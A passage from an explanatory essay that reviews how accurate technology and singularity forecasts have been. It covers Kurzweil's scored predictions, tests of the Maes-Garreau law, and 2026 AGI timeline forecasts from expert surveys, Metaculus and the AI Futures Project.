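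They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Nearly all the singularity forecasts, however, were too early, so an allowance for error based on ordinary technology forecasts would be too small for them.

The study was part of a project for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the project first checked 310 forecasts and later 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods in the larger set beat a random guess. Even with the larger set, the researchers couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

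### Kurzweil's lists

Kurzweil is the easiest singularity forecaster to score, because he published long lists of predictions for particular years. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) took 172 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers marked them on a five-point scale, and 42 per cent of their marks were "true" or "weakly true", against 46 per cent "false" or "weakly false". A second group was harsher, with 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Kurzweil had scored himself as correct on 102 of 108 predictions in one count and 127 of 147 in another.

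Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results: 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. These predictions looked twice as far ahead as those in the first exercise, and their success rate was roughly half that of the more favourable first group.

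These percentages depend on how the scorer divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's method counts this as one false prediction and one true one, although it took no foresight to predict that local roads would stay mostly conventional. A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the trend. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to take place remotely by 2019. The volunteers mostly judged this false, but a few months later the pandemic briefly made it true.

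*Halfway to the Singularity* argues that Kurzweil was right about the direction of change but wrong about its pace, because many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. If he is always ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029, but if change runs at half the speed he expected, that should take until 2039, forty years after he made them rather than twenty.

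Neither version fits all the fields. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that Kurzweil's forecasts about software, such as translation and speech recognition, did much better than those about hardware and biology. He expected chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon. A single correction for optimism would therefore make his AI forecasts too late and leave his medical ones too early. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he began studying technological trends because he thought businesses usually fail by getting their timing wrong.

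### What the studies leave out

These studies score forecasts one at a time. None tests whether forecasts are more accurate when several agree on a date, so they provide no direct evidence about convergence.

Kott and Perconti merged similar statements among the 95 made by their five authors, which left 81, so some forecasts had the support of two or three authors. They could have checked whether those forecasts scored better than the rest, but this would only have tested agreement about a single technology. To test Broderick's argument, someone would have to collect past cases in which forecasts for different technologies pointed to the same few years and count how often a transition followed, though there may be too few such cases.

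The odds of a forecast coming true fall quickly when it needs several things to go right. Suppose a transition requires one information technology and two physical ones, and each forecast has the success rate that Kott and Perconti found. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is 0.87 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 37 per cent. With Albright's rates, taking 80 per cent for computing and 50 per cent for the others, it is 20 per cent. Both figures would be higher if the errors were positively correlated. But a laser-guided tank shell is much easier to forecast than a molecular assembler, so the true odds for the Spike were probably worse.

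### Do forecasters pick dates within their own lifetimes?

People often attribute singularity forecasts to the forecaster's fear of death. In 2007, Kevin Kelly proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", which is that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them. If this were true, forecasters of a similar age would agree even without evidence.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the claim on a collection of predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster was likely to die for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55 (22 per cent) dated human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over fifty years, any ten-year window would have contained 20 per cent of them.

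AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reaches the same conclusion by correlating forecasters' ages with how long they expect to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own lives, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but the correlation is −0.017, practically zero.

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for the idea that forecasters often place AI about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions by people they labelled experts, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by people they labelled non-experts. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One would expect this pattern if forecasters avoid dates that are very near or very far away.

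Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from misreading a spreadsheet. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake.

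Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Researchers working specifically on general AI placed its arrival 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions, futurists in 47 per cent and other AI researchers in 27 per cent. For everyone else the figure was 13 per cent, and half of their predictions were for more than 75 years away. The groups are small, but the differences between them suggest how much a collection drawn mainly from enthusiasts can favour early dates.

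The habit of forecasting twenty years ahead may also account for some of the agreement in the 1990s. Drexler's forecast of 1995 and BT's of 1996 were each for exactly twenty years ahead, and Kurzweil's of 1999 was for about twenty-one. The forecasts concerned an assembler, an artificial brain and a cheap computer, which had little else in common.

### Where forecasts stand now

Forecasters today mostly give dates for AI alone. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions), published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To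 count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, listed much earlier dates in July 2026. Its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker system has to do well on a university entrance exam and a video game, among other tests. The stronger one also has to control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts give even earlier dates, but only for AI research.

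| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI that can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
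| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Part of the 23-year gap between the first and last rows comes from disagreement about the speed of progress. The institute wrote in its 2026 report on AI research that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and both its survey and the Metaculus list came before METR's November findings. Different definitions also account for part of the gap. An AI could transform AI research in 2027 and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher for years, so the AI Futures Project and the institute's experts could both be right.

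The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which is easy to miss. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80 per cent, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent. The year by which the median expert thinks AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is therefore later than 2050. This calculation is approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately. Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project attach different conditions to their dates, so the dates in the table can't simply be averaged.

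Two forecasts can also give the same year for very different events. The superforecasters' 2047 is a forecast of what AI can do at work, and it matches Roodman's median year for infinite economic output. The experts' 2050 matches the latest year Broderick gave for the Spike. Modis expects a smaller milestone than AI around the same year, with technological change slowing down.
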